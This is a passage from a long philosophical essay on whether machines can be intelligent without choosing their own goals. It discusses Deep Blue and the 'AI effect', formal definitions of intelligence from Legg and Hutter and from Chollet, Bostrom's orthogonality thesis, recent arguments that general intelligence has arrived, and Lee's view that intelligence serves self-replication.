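The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Tesler's slogan in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In the same book, he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might decline a game, saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He expected a machine with enough ability to also have preferences about how to use it.

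IBM's Deep Blue had no such preferences. It searched through moves and replies like other chess engines, but special chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second. In February 1996 it won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Kasparov wrote in Time that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence" across the table. Hofstadter, however, told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said one could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

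Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in their May 1997 rematch. Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine, because one of its games seemed too human, but IBM denied this. On its website, IBM gave "no" as the short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, and attributed the machine's strength largely to computing power.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, disagreed. He wrote in The New York Times that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He and Hofstadter used the same comparison, and they didn't disagree about how the machine worked. Hofstadter reserved the word "thought" for something like the human way of playing, while McDermott was willing to use it for a different way of getting the same result.

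Kasparov later changed his mind, writing in *Deep Thinking* (2017) that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. In the same year, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions a second, while Stockfish examined tens of millions. If people had dismissed chess machines only because they relied on brute force, AlphaZero should have made them reconsider. Kasparov admired its style, but few people went back to treating chess as a test of intelligence.

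At least three things could explain this history. People may have wanted to protect what makes humans distinctive. They may have stopped being impressed once they could see how the machine worked. Or they may have learned that chess requires less intelligence than they had thought, which would be a good reason to change their minds.

### Protecting what is distinctively human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, looked for the protective motive in five studies with 5,111 participants in total. They began with a list of 20 human attributes (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*). They expected people to see ten of these as shared with AI (including using language, using logic, doing computations and recognising faces) and the other ten as distinctive to humans (including having culture, holding beliefs, being moral,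 feeling love and having desires).

To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main test, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable features of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the others did. With about 400 people in each group, a study can usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so a reliable difference may still be small.

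Santoro and Monin then tested two other explanations in separate studies. One was that thinking of anything non-human in human terms would produce the effect, whether or not it was AI. The other was that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. Neither explained the effect. In the last study, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing, and ratings of the distinctive attributes still rose. Those participants had learned nothing about how any system worked, so seeing a mechanism cannot explain their answers.

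The results support Tesler's account of the motive, but they don't quite show what he described. Participants said what was essential to being human, and someone can consider love essential without considering it part of intelligence. Reading about AI also didn't make participants consider shared attributes such as logic less essential, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Santoro and Monin say in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people gave more importance only to the attributes they assume AI cannot yet emulate. With chess, by contrast, people lowered their opinion of the ability that the machine had acquired.

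The studies also took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use these tools every day still feel threatened by news of AI.

A later study, *Moving the Goal Posts*, compared judgements of art from before and after ChatGPT's release, using discussions in Reddit's art forums and critics' reviews on Artnet, an art-market website. After the release, people judging art gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to criteria that do, than they had before. This comparison cannot isolate ChatGPT as the cause, because several popular image generators had appeared earlier in 2022 and arguably challenged artists more directly than a program that wrote text.

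The study's pre-registered experiment, for which the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data, is better evidence of cause. Some participants evaluated a sculpture made by AI and then one made by a person, while others evaluated only human-made sculptures. Those who had seen the AI's work gave more importance to criteria that apply less to AI when they judged the human's work, even though the human artist had done nothing different.

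Contact with machines doesn't always make people emphasise what is special about humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that autonomous agents can make people see others as less human, because people start to judge humans more like they judge the machines. The effect reversed when the machines had capabilities incompatible with being human. A need to protect human distinctiveness therefore influences some judgements, but it doesn't necessarily explain every doubt about machine intelligence.

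### Seeing the mechanism

Brooks's remark about magic suggests a different cause, which doesn't require people to feel threatened. Turing had described it in his 1948 report, under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself, and that we are not much tempted to see intelligence in behaviour we can explain and predict. One person might therefore consider an object intelligent and another might not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

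Turing applied the idea to people too. In a BBC radio debate, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), he said that if one could see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, one would regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking.

Scholars disagree about what Turing meant by "emotional". Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that he thought of intelligence somewhat as many philosophers think of colour. An object is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, and a machine would be intelligent only if it appeared so to suitable observers. The machine's own properties would matter too. On this reading, an engineer who knows every rule may be the wrong judge. The philosopher Peter Millican instead reads the passage as a warning against prejudice, which means the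 engineer should take care not to let that knowledge become a prejudice. Neither reading implies that finding a machine's mechanism shows it was not intelligent.

A complete explanation of how a machine works does not show that the machine lacks intelligence. Human thinking presumably has a mechanism too, and neuroscientists may one day describe it in detail, but their description would not show that people had never been intelligent.

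Some experimental evidence also suggests that seeing a mechanism doesn't have the effect Turing and Brooks expected. Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson (2017) let people watch a small robot, either in person or on video. Some of them also saw a live display of how the robot was choosing its actions. The display greatly improved their understanding of what the robot was doing but did not change how intelligent they thought it was. In one condition, people who saw the display were more likely to say the robot was thinking.

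The robot was simple, and the display showed an outline of its decisions rather than every calculation. The observers may never have been impressed enough to be disappointed. A better test of Brooks's claim would start with something that seems brilliant and explain it to only half the audience. For now, the idea that explanation destroys the appearance of intelligence rests more on anecdotes, like those about Deep Blue, than on experiments.

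### Learning that the task needed less

Knowing which mechanism a system uses can help us a lot in judging its intelligence, though the mere fact that it has one is almost no help. Suppose a student answers every exam question correctly, and we then find that she had memorised the answer sheet. We should think less of her performance, and nobody would accuse us of unfairly changing our standards, because we had treated her answers as a sign of understanding and she had produced them without it.

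Hofstadter's change of mind about chess fits this description. In 1979 he predicted that playing chess at the highest level would require general intelligence, but he didn't define intelligence as playing chess well. When Deep Blue refuted the prediction, he could either call Deep Blue generally intelligent, which was plainly false, or accept that chess required less than he had thought.

The same kind of calculation that separated motive from skill in the argument about credit makes this clearer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the match we put the probability that a machine has general intelligence at 0.1. We think that a generally intelligent machine would beat the champion with probability 0.5, and that a machine without general intelligence would do so with probability 0.01. After a win, the probability of general intelligence is

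(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

Then we look inside and find that fast search alone gives a machine without general intelligence the same 0.5 chance, so the probability falls back to 0.1. This is an ordinary correction, and staying at 0.85 just to avoid being called inconsistent would be a mistake.

Something similar probably happened with arithmetic. Santoro and Monin remark in the SPSP summary that hand-held calculators made mental algebra irrelevant to demonstrating true intelligence. Quick and accurate calculation may go along with other abilities in people, but a calculator has no other abilities.

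The correction lowers the probability that Deep Blue was intelligent in general but doesn't cast doubt on its skill at chess, which is why McDermott could call it a little bit intelligent. The correction also has to apply to people, so anyone who decides that fast search is not thinking should say the same of a person who solves a puzzle by trying every possibility. Hofstadter could consistently keep admiring Kasparov because no human can examine 200 million positions a second, so Kasparov must have been doing something else.

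John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in Science in 1997 that Deep Blue's need for many millions of times as much computing as a human player showed how little researchers understood about intelligence. This sort of criticism is more useful because researchers can learn from it what was missing and what a better machine would have to do.

The correction is harder to defend when a single system does many different things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its critics could explain its success with one shortcut. A language model that writes programs, translates and proves theorems would need many unrelated shortcuts, or a method general enough to start to look like intelligence. Even so, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes a dinner with Aleks Jakulin, an entrepreneur who said he was impressed by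 the new language models but asserted that they were clearly not intelligent.

The post treats this as a question of semantics, since conventional usage determines what words mean. If English speakers gradually stop applying "intelligent" to anything a machine does, they will not be misusing the word. But they will have learned nothing new about machines from the change, and they could no longer use "machines are not intelligent" as evidence that there is something machines cannot do.

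### How old the complaint about goals is

Critics move the goalposts when they adopt a criterion, or start to rely on it, after machines have met an earlier one. The complaint about human-given goals is too old to have begun that way. Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon who later took part in the BBC discussion with Turing, made it in a 1949 lecture, before any computer had played a game of chess. He said that a machine "can answer only problems given to it" and that its operator had arranged the method in advance.

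| Year | Critic | Complaint | What machines could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1843 | Lovelace | The engine originates nothing and needs people who know how to order each operation | Nobody had built a general-purpose computer |
| 1949 | Jefferson | The machine answers only the problems it is given, by a method arranged in advance | Electronic computers could carry out long calculations |
| 1960 | Samuel | Any intentions are the programmer's | A draughts program could beat its author |
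| 2020 | Lee | AI solves problems that humans chose | Programs had beaten champions at chess and Go |

Lovelace's complaint was mainly about method, so the clearest early statement about problems that people give to machines is Jefferson's. Even his statement predates the name "AI effect" and nearly all the successes that people have since stopped counting as intelligence. Turing was already describing the effect in the 1952 broadcast. He said that when people see how a machine could do something, they call the method rather base and say "I wouldn't call it thinking".

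Jefferson's lecture also shows how an old criterion can look like a new one. He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", so he required both the work and a particular reason for producing it. Machines now write sonnets on request. A critic who objects today that the machine had no wish to write one is applying a condition that Jefferson's demand already included, though the critic may seem to have retreated to it.

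The complaint may still have become more important to the people who make it. In 1949 Jefferson could object both to who chose the problem and to the method. Learning programs have since made the objection to method much weaker, so a critic who wants to reach the same conclusion has to rely more on who chose the problem. Santoro and Monin's experiments suggest that news about AI could encourage this. Their participants rated distinctively human attributes, which included having desires, as more essential to being human after reading about AI. This would be a change in emphasis, and a person can sincerely hold a view for years before having much reason to mention it.

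However, the complaint's long history is weaker evidence of its stability than it looks. Chess was also a stable criterion for intelligence, from at least Shannon's 1950 paper until Deep Blue began to win. People had no reason to give it up while no machine could meet it. The demand that machines set their own goals has also gone largely untested, because people still choose most of the problems that machines work on. Critics who want to show that they won't abandon this demand the way others abandoned chess could say now what kind of goal-setting would satisfy them.

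## Definitions of intelligence that do not ask where the goal came from

Some of the best-known definitions of intelligence in AI research do not require the ability to set one's own goals. John McCarthy's, which Legg and Hutter (2007) quote in *Universal Intelligence*, is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" excludes other things that help someone reach a goal, such as height. A taller person can get a book from a high shelf more easily, but only working out that a chair would help counts as intelligence. The definition does not depend on why the person wants the book or whether somebody sent them to fetch it.

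Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, defines intelligence in nearly the same way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. He also wrote that machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them, and he called this way of building AI the "standard model". Russell agrees with Daeyeol Lee that machines get their objectives from people, but he doesn't infer that they lack intelligence.

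Russell does think the standard model is a mistake, but his reason is that people are bad at stating what they want, and a machine that is very good at achieving a badly stated objective can do a lot of damage. The backwards Roomba is a harmless example of such an objective. He proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. These machines would depend on people's goals even more than present ones do, but by his definition that would not make them less intelligent.

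### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter expressed this idea mathematically. They had gathered about 70 definitions from psychologists, AI researchers and others in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), and condensed what these had in common into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

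They included goals because nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent without one, though it might be intelligent in some abstract sense. They then needed a way to tell the agent its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would rule out dogs and most machines of the time. So they used a reward, as an animal trainer does. In a narrow sense a dog's goal is always to get treats, but the trainer can make it do almost anything by changing what earns one.

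In their framework, an environment is a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets after each action. In one of their examples, a player earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess "one", which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess.

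The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that keeps the total reward to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They wanted a measure that would, on average, reward agents for following it.

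Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist does very well in one, and a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4875. The generalist scores higher, at 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, even though the specialist does much better in the environment that has the largest weight.

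Deep Blue is a far more extreme specialist. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so the measure gives it little weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing useful anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would rank below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. The measure captures what many people felt was missing from Deep Blue in 1997 without taking into account that IBM had chosen the game.

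The goal in this formula is part of the environment. If we change the coin game so that wrong guesses earn the dollar, it becomes a different environment with the opposite goal. The formula has terms for how complex the environment is and how much reward the agent earns, but none for who or what determined which outcomes earn a reward. The agent's score would be the same whether that was a programmer or evolution.

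However, the formula is not quite neutral about goal autonomy, because an agent that ignored the reward to pursue a goal of its own would score lower, no matter how cleverly it did so. If the only reward in chess were for winning, Hofstadter's imagined program that preferred poetry would score nothing for the games it declined to play.

Legg and Hutter also considered letting the agent control its own rewards. They concluded that this would make the framework meaningless, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compared to a person taking drugs. They accepted that a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent based on it, much as pain does in people, but for simplicity they made it part of the environment. Moving the goal system inside the agent would not mean that the agent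 had chosen its goals, since people don't choose to feel pain when they are burned.

### How the programming language changes the score

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. Suppose environment B takes one more bit to describe in another language, so its K is 3 and its weight is 0.125. The specialist now scores 0.475 and the generalist 0.45, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

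Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Switching languages can lengthen the shortest program for an environment by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That is a small change in K for a complicated environment, but the weights are powers of two, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, and admitted that they had no elegant solution. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a suitably perverse choice of language can distort the scores so badly that the measure is "entirely subjective".

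There is also no general method for computing K, so nobody can calculate a real system's exact score. The formula is more useful as a precise statement of one possible definition of intelligence than as a test.

### Chollet and the cost of learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because engineers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula for a system that reaches a required level of skill is roughly

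intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty measures how much the task requires beyond what the system met in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is what it took in while learning.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its result is 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2. The second needs experience of 3.9, so its result is 0.8 / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.2. They would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the first is ten times as intelligent at this task.

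Chollet therefore defended the critics who said that chess programs were not thinking. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, but a program may have got its skill in some other way. He wrote that people who complain of an "AI effect" confuse a process with its product, because the intelligence lay in the researchers' work of creating the program, not in the program itself.

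The researchers get the credit here because they did the learning, not because they set the problem. They would still get it if someone else had told them to work on chess. AlphaZero is harder to dismiss in this way, since it worked out its own strategy. But it played about 44 million games against itself to do so, far more than any human could play in a lifetime, so it would not score well for efficiency.

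In Chollet's framework, an experimenter chooses the tasks and decides how to score them. In his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, but players still have to discover the goal rather than choose it. Chollet does want systems that can handle situations their creators did not plan for without further human help, but a system with this operational autonomy could get the highest possible score without ever choosing a task.

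One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is one way of showing intelligence. Legg and Hutter had rejected definitions that count how much computing a system uses. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet is mainly concerned with knowledge and experience rather than computing. On that point his approach is closer to Legg and Hutter's than it looks, because an agent that learns slowly also misses rewards in their environments.

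### The orthogonality thesis

All these definitions separate how well a system achieves goals from which goals it has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this separation explicit in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it is. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paper clips.

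Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is easy to believe on that definition, because skill at finding means to an end doesn't commit anyone to a particular end. For example, if a programmer reverses a chess engine's scoring rule so that being checkmated becomes the best result, the same search will find clever ways to lose. Bostrom qualified the thesis with the words "more or less" because there are limits. A thermostat cannot have the goal of proving theorems, because nothing in it could represent a theorem. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, not which goals intelligent machines are likely to have.

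The orthogonality thesis concerns what a goal is, not where it came from. "Win at chess" is the same final goal whether a programmer wrote it or a machine arrived at it on its own. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still refuse to call a machine intelligent unless it had chosen its goal.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis matters to people who think that a machine can be highly intelligent while serving a goal that others gave it. If highly intelligent agents had to adopt certain goals, a very intelligent machine would abandon any other goal that people gave it. A machine that kept making paper clips because someone had told it to would therefore not be very intelligent. If Bostrom's thesis is true, that conclusion does not follow. The thesis is also hard to reconcile with Wiener's view that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, because doing what one is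 told is itself a possible final goal. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a truly intelligent agent would reflect on its goals and give up the foolish ones.

### The case that general intelligence has arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment piece published in Nature that February, argues that machines already have general intelligence. It starts from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which does not mention where the system's goals came from. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist, Leon Bergen a linguist and David Danks a philosopher and data scientist, all at the University of California San Diego.

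Much of their argument is about fairness. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the four think we should judge machines the same way. No person knows everything or is good at everything, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson in the university's account of the piece. The lowest level is holding an adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test at the same university, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the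 best language models had already reached the first two levels, and they did not think general intelligence required the third.

They also answered the objection that language models lack agency. They conceded that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do", and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they denied that intelligence requires autonomy. As an example, they described the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess whom the ancient Greeks consulted about the future, as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. According to Johnson, they hold that more autonomy does not make AI systems more intelligent, though it does make responsible design more urgent.

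The example works well on anyone who already finds the Oracle intelligent, but Will Conner did not think that was enough. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, he suggested that general intelligence plausibly requires the ability to transfer knowledge between fields, "form new goals in response to novel situations", and pursue those goals adaptively. He pointed out that Chen and colleagues had stated that autonomy was unnecessary but had not really argued for it. Conner said he was no expert, but his complaint seems fair, because a critic who thinks goals are essential can reply that the Oracle is merely a reliable source of answers.

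The "new goals" in Conner's condition could include subgoals or mean only final goals. If they include subgoals, current agents already meet the condition. The coding agent that installed a missing library and wrote a script to reproduce a bug had formed new goals in response to a situation that nobody had described to it. If he means only final goals, current agents don't clearly meet the condition, but then he needs to explain why a system that can work out everything else would become more intelligent by also choosing its final goals.

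Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence seemed to shift during their piece. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics object that some human tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection an anthropocentric bias. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Story replied that such an alien might well be intelligent but would not have general intelligence as Chen and colleagues had defined it.

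The same point could apply to goals. People decide what to work on every day, and this looks like a cognitive task. If general intelligence means being able to do almost all cognitive tasks that humans can do, perhaps it includes choosing goals. Chen and colleagues could reply that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, and that a language model will choose a research question and give reasons for its choice if someone asks it to. It doesn't normally choose one without being asked, but that is a difference in when the model uses the ability, and doesn't obviously show that the model lacks it.

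Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to judging intelligence by output. In principle, a large enough look-up table could contain a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any typed test, but Maudlin says that only the people who programmed it would be intelligent. He concludes that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that considering it is not a bias against machines.

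Legg and Hutter had already considered this objection, which goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. They accepted that a gigantic lookup table would count as intelligent if it did well in a huge range of environments, because they cared only about what a system could do. Under Chollet's definition, the table would score zero, because somebody would have put every answer into it beforehand and using it would involve no generalisation.

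I think Maudlin's example is a good reason to prefer a definition that takes account of how a system got its skill, but it doesn't support the complaint about human-given goals. The table is unintelligent because people supplied its whole method, and it would still only be looking up answers if we added a device that let it pick its own questions.

Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet too. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year, so slow learning need not mean less intelligence. The two do play equally well, but most people would probably guess that the one-year player was cleverer. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher commenting on the Daily Nous post, thought the comparison missed how large the gap is between children and language models. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the data that a model needs, and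 she took this to mean that children recognise patterns while models rely on the quantity of data.

### Strange intelligence

Some of these disagreements arise because people expect intelligence to be a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as an ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. They argue that no one can reduce this ability to one number without making arbitrary choices.

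Their reason is that there are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. Someone could devise "Model X", which gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different figure. This is why the specialist and the generalist changed places when the weight of one environment was halved. A human-centred weighting would be just as arbitrary, they argue, because people cope with only a small share of possible environments and tasks. We do badly in the deep sea and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

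Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways we don't see in people. A system may be superhuman in one field and poor in another, and even within one field it may follow a brilliant insight with a mistake that hardly any human would make. If they are right, a silly mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks great general intelligence. Nor does a high IQ score show that a system has it, because a test that predicts other abilities in humans may not predict them in machines. This weakens arguments, like Yann LeCun's, based on robots' inability to match an eight-year-old. It doesn't affect Lee's complaint, since a system could have a humanlike pattern of abilities and still get every goal from its users.

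### Which definitions researchers accept

People have never agreed much about what intelligence is. Chollet mentions that when two dozen prominent psychologists were asked to define it in 1986, they all gave somewhat different answers. AI researchers have since polled their colleagues, as Monett and Lewis (2018) did for *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*.

A more recent survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), collected complete answers from 303 researchers. The three criteria they agreed on most were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and a system can have all three while working on problems that people chose. Only 29% regarded the language systems of the time as intelligent. Another 86 people began the survey but didn't finish it. The paper suggests that even researchers interested enough to volunteer may find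 it hard to define intelligence. The volunteers may also not be typical of researchers in general.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often leave the role of goals unclear. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) rated five kinds of definition on whether they specify precisely if a system must set its own goals. A definition could rate highly whether it required this, ruled it out or treated it as a matter of degree.

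| Kind of definition | What a system has to do | How clear it is about goal-setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Match or beat people at a range of cognitive tasks | Low |
| Economic | Do most economically valuable work at least as well as people | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Perform well across many kinds of task, at one of several levels | High |
| Psychometric | Match a well-educated adult across the main cognitive abilities | Partial |
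| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Partial |

One author made these ratings and nobody else has checked them, but they show how easily two people can misunderstand each other. Someone who says that a model has AGI because it outperforms most adults may never have considered whether AGI requires a system to have its own goals. The only definition with a high rating treats autonomy as a separate scale, so a system can reach any level of AGI without autonomy.

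None of these definitions would distinguish between two systems that perform equally well on every task but behave differently when left alone, one doing nothing until the next request and the other investigating something nobody had mentioned. Researchers could test part of this difference by rewarding a system for finding good questions, much as Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi studied problem finding in art students. That would measure how well the system chooses questions, but the researchers would still have set the goal of finding good ones. To learn what a system would pursue on its own, they would have to give it no task or score and watch what it did.

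## Definitions of intelligence that require goals of one's own

Some definitions make goals part of intelligence, but their proponents disagree about what makes a goal a system's own. Depending on the definition, the goal must benefit the system, or the system must choose it, be able to question it, or only try to achieve it. A machine could meet some of these conditions while pursuing a goal that a person gave it. Two critics who say that AI has no goals of its own may therefore be making different objections.

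### Intelligence as a function of life

The Next Web reports that Daeyeol Lee defines intelligence as life's ability "to solve complex problems in a variety of environments for its self-replication". In a talk covered by The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, he explained that he had added the part about life because a more ordinary definition leaves open who picks the problem and who decides which solution is good. With this addition, we can compare solutions by how much they increase the rate of replication. He had told Johns Hopkins Medicine that without this constraint there is no objective way to determine whether a solution is intelligent.

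His theory starts with genes, which fix how bacteria and plants respond to things like light and food. Their behaviour therefore improves only through evolution, which is far too slow to deal with a predator that has just appeared. An animal with a brain can also learn during its lifetime.

Lee describes this arrangement with principal-agent theory, which economists use when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, as shareholders rely on a manager. Genes are the principal and the brain is their agent. Like a manager, a brain has some freedom to pursue rewards that don't help its principal, as happens in addiction. But evolution eliminates brains whose choices prevent their genes from replicating.

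Lee thinks of people as the principal and AI as their agent. He calls AI a "surrogate" of human intelligence because people build machines to solve problems that people find hard or impossible. He expects people to remain the principal as long as computers don't physically reproduce themselves.

Lee illustrates the idea with a parasitic worm, *Leucochloridium paradoxum*, that lives in snails but has to get into a bird to reproduce. Infected snails tend to move into exposed, sunny places, where birds eat them. Because this movement benefits the worm, Lee credits the worm with the intelligence rather than the snail. Similarly, he credits designers with the intelligence of what their AI does.

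Lee's theory helps explain why intelligence evolved and why animals learn, but it doesn't follow that only things that replicate can be intelligent. Hearts evolved because pumping blood kept animals alive long enough to reproduce, but an artificial heart also pumps blood. Lee reached his conclusion about machines by putting the words "for its self-replication" into his definition, not by finding out anything about machines.

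Lee did have a reason for putting them there. Someone had to invent chess before there could be a good chess move, but nobody had to decide that organisms replicate. However, if we judged by replication rate alone, some bacteria would be far more intelligent than people, because they can divide every 20 minutes or so. Lee avoids this by also asking which life forms solve more complex problems in a broader range of environments. We can't work out which problems are complex from the rate of replication, so an observer has to decide that, much as Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weight their environments.

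Bacteria and plants are still intelligent to some degree under Lee's definition. He mentions the Venus flytrap, which counts the electrical signals its prey sets off before it closes. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* disagrees, saying that bacteria are alive but not intelligent, that language models are intelligent but not alive, and that "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Observing more bacteria would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree about everything bacteria do.

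Infertile people are a harder case for Lee. A woman who becomes infertile solves problems as well as before, though her solutions can no longer help her reproduce. Lee could reply that the replication of genes is what matters, and that relatives share genes. Sterile worker bees help replicate their genes by raising the queen's offspring, and an infertile woman may do the same by helping her nieces.

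A definition that ties intelligence to replicating oneself or one's relatives has trouble accounting for Isaac Newton, who had no children and whose theory of gravity did little to help his relatives. A better answer is that Newton inherited his abilities from ancestors whose brains had helped them reproduce. But then his intelligence depends on where his brain came from rather than on whose replication his solutions serve. If a machine solved the same problems in the same way, the only remaining reason to call it unintelligent would be that it didn't inherit its abilities from such ancestors.

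Lee also doesn't require a system to choose its goals. A bacterium doesn't choose to replicate, but on his theory replication is the bacterium's own goal because it benefits the bacterium's own kind. A machine that abandoned its assigned work to study beetles would have chosen a goal but would still fail Lee's test. A robot that people designed to copy itself might pass, since Lee told Johns Hopkins Medicine that people may eventually create artificial life and that only then will they have created true artificial intelligence. Although Lee complains that humans choose AI's problems, his theory seems to allow a human-given goal as long as that goal is the machine's own replication.

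In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) similarly defines intelligence in biological terms, as the ability to survive. This makes all living things "tautologically" successful and therefore intelligent. He argues that an AI's intelligence belongs to its creators, as with any other tool, unless the AI is an artificial organism. An organism depends precariously on its surroundings, he reasons, so what happens there matters to it, whereas nothing happens to a chess program if it loses.

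That reason is more informative than the definition alone, but it concerns whether a system cares about a problem. It doesn't obviously bear on whether the system can solve the problem, since students sometimes pass exams they don't care about.

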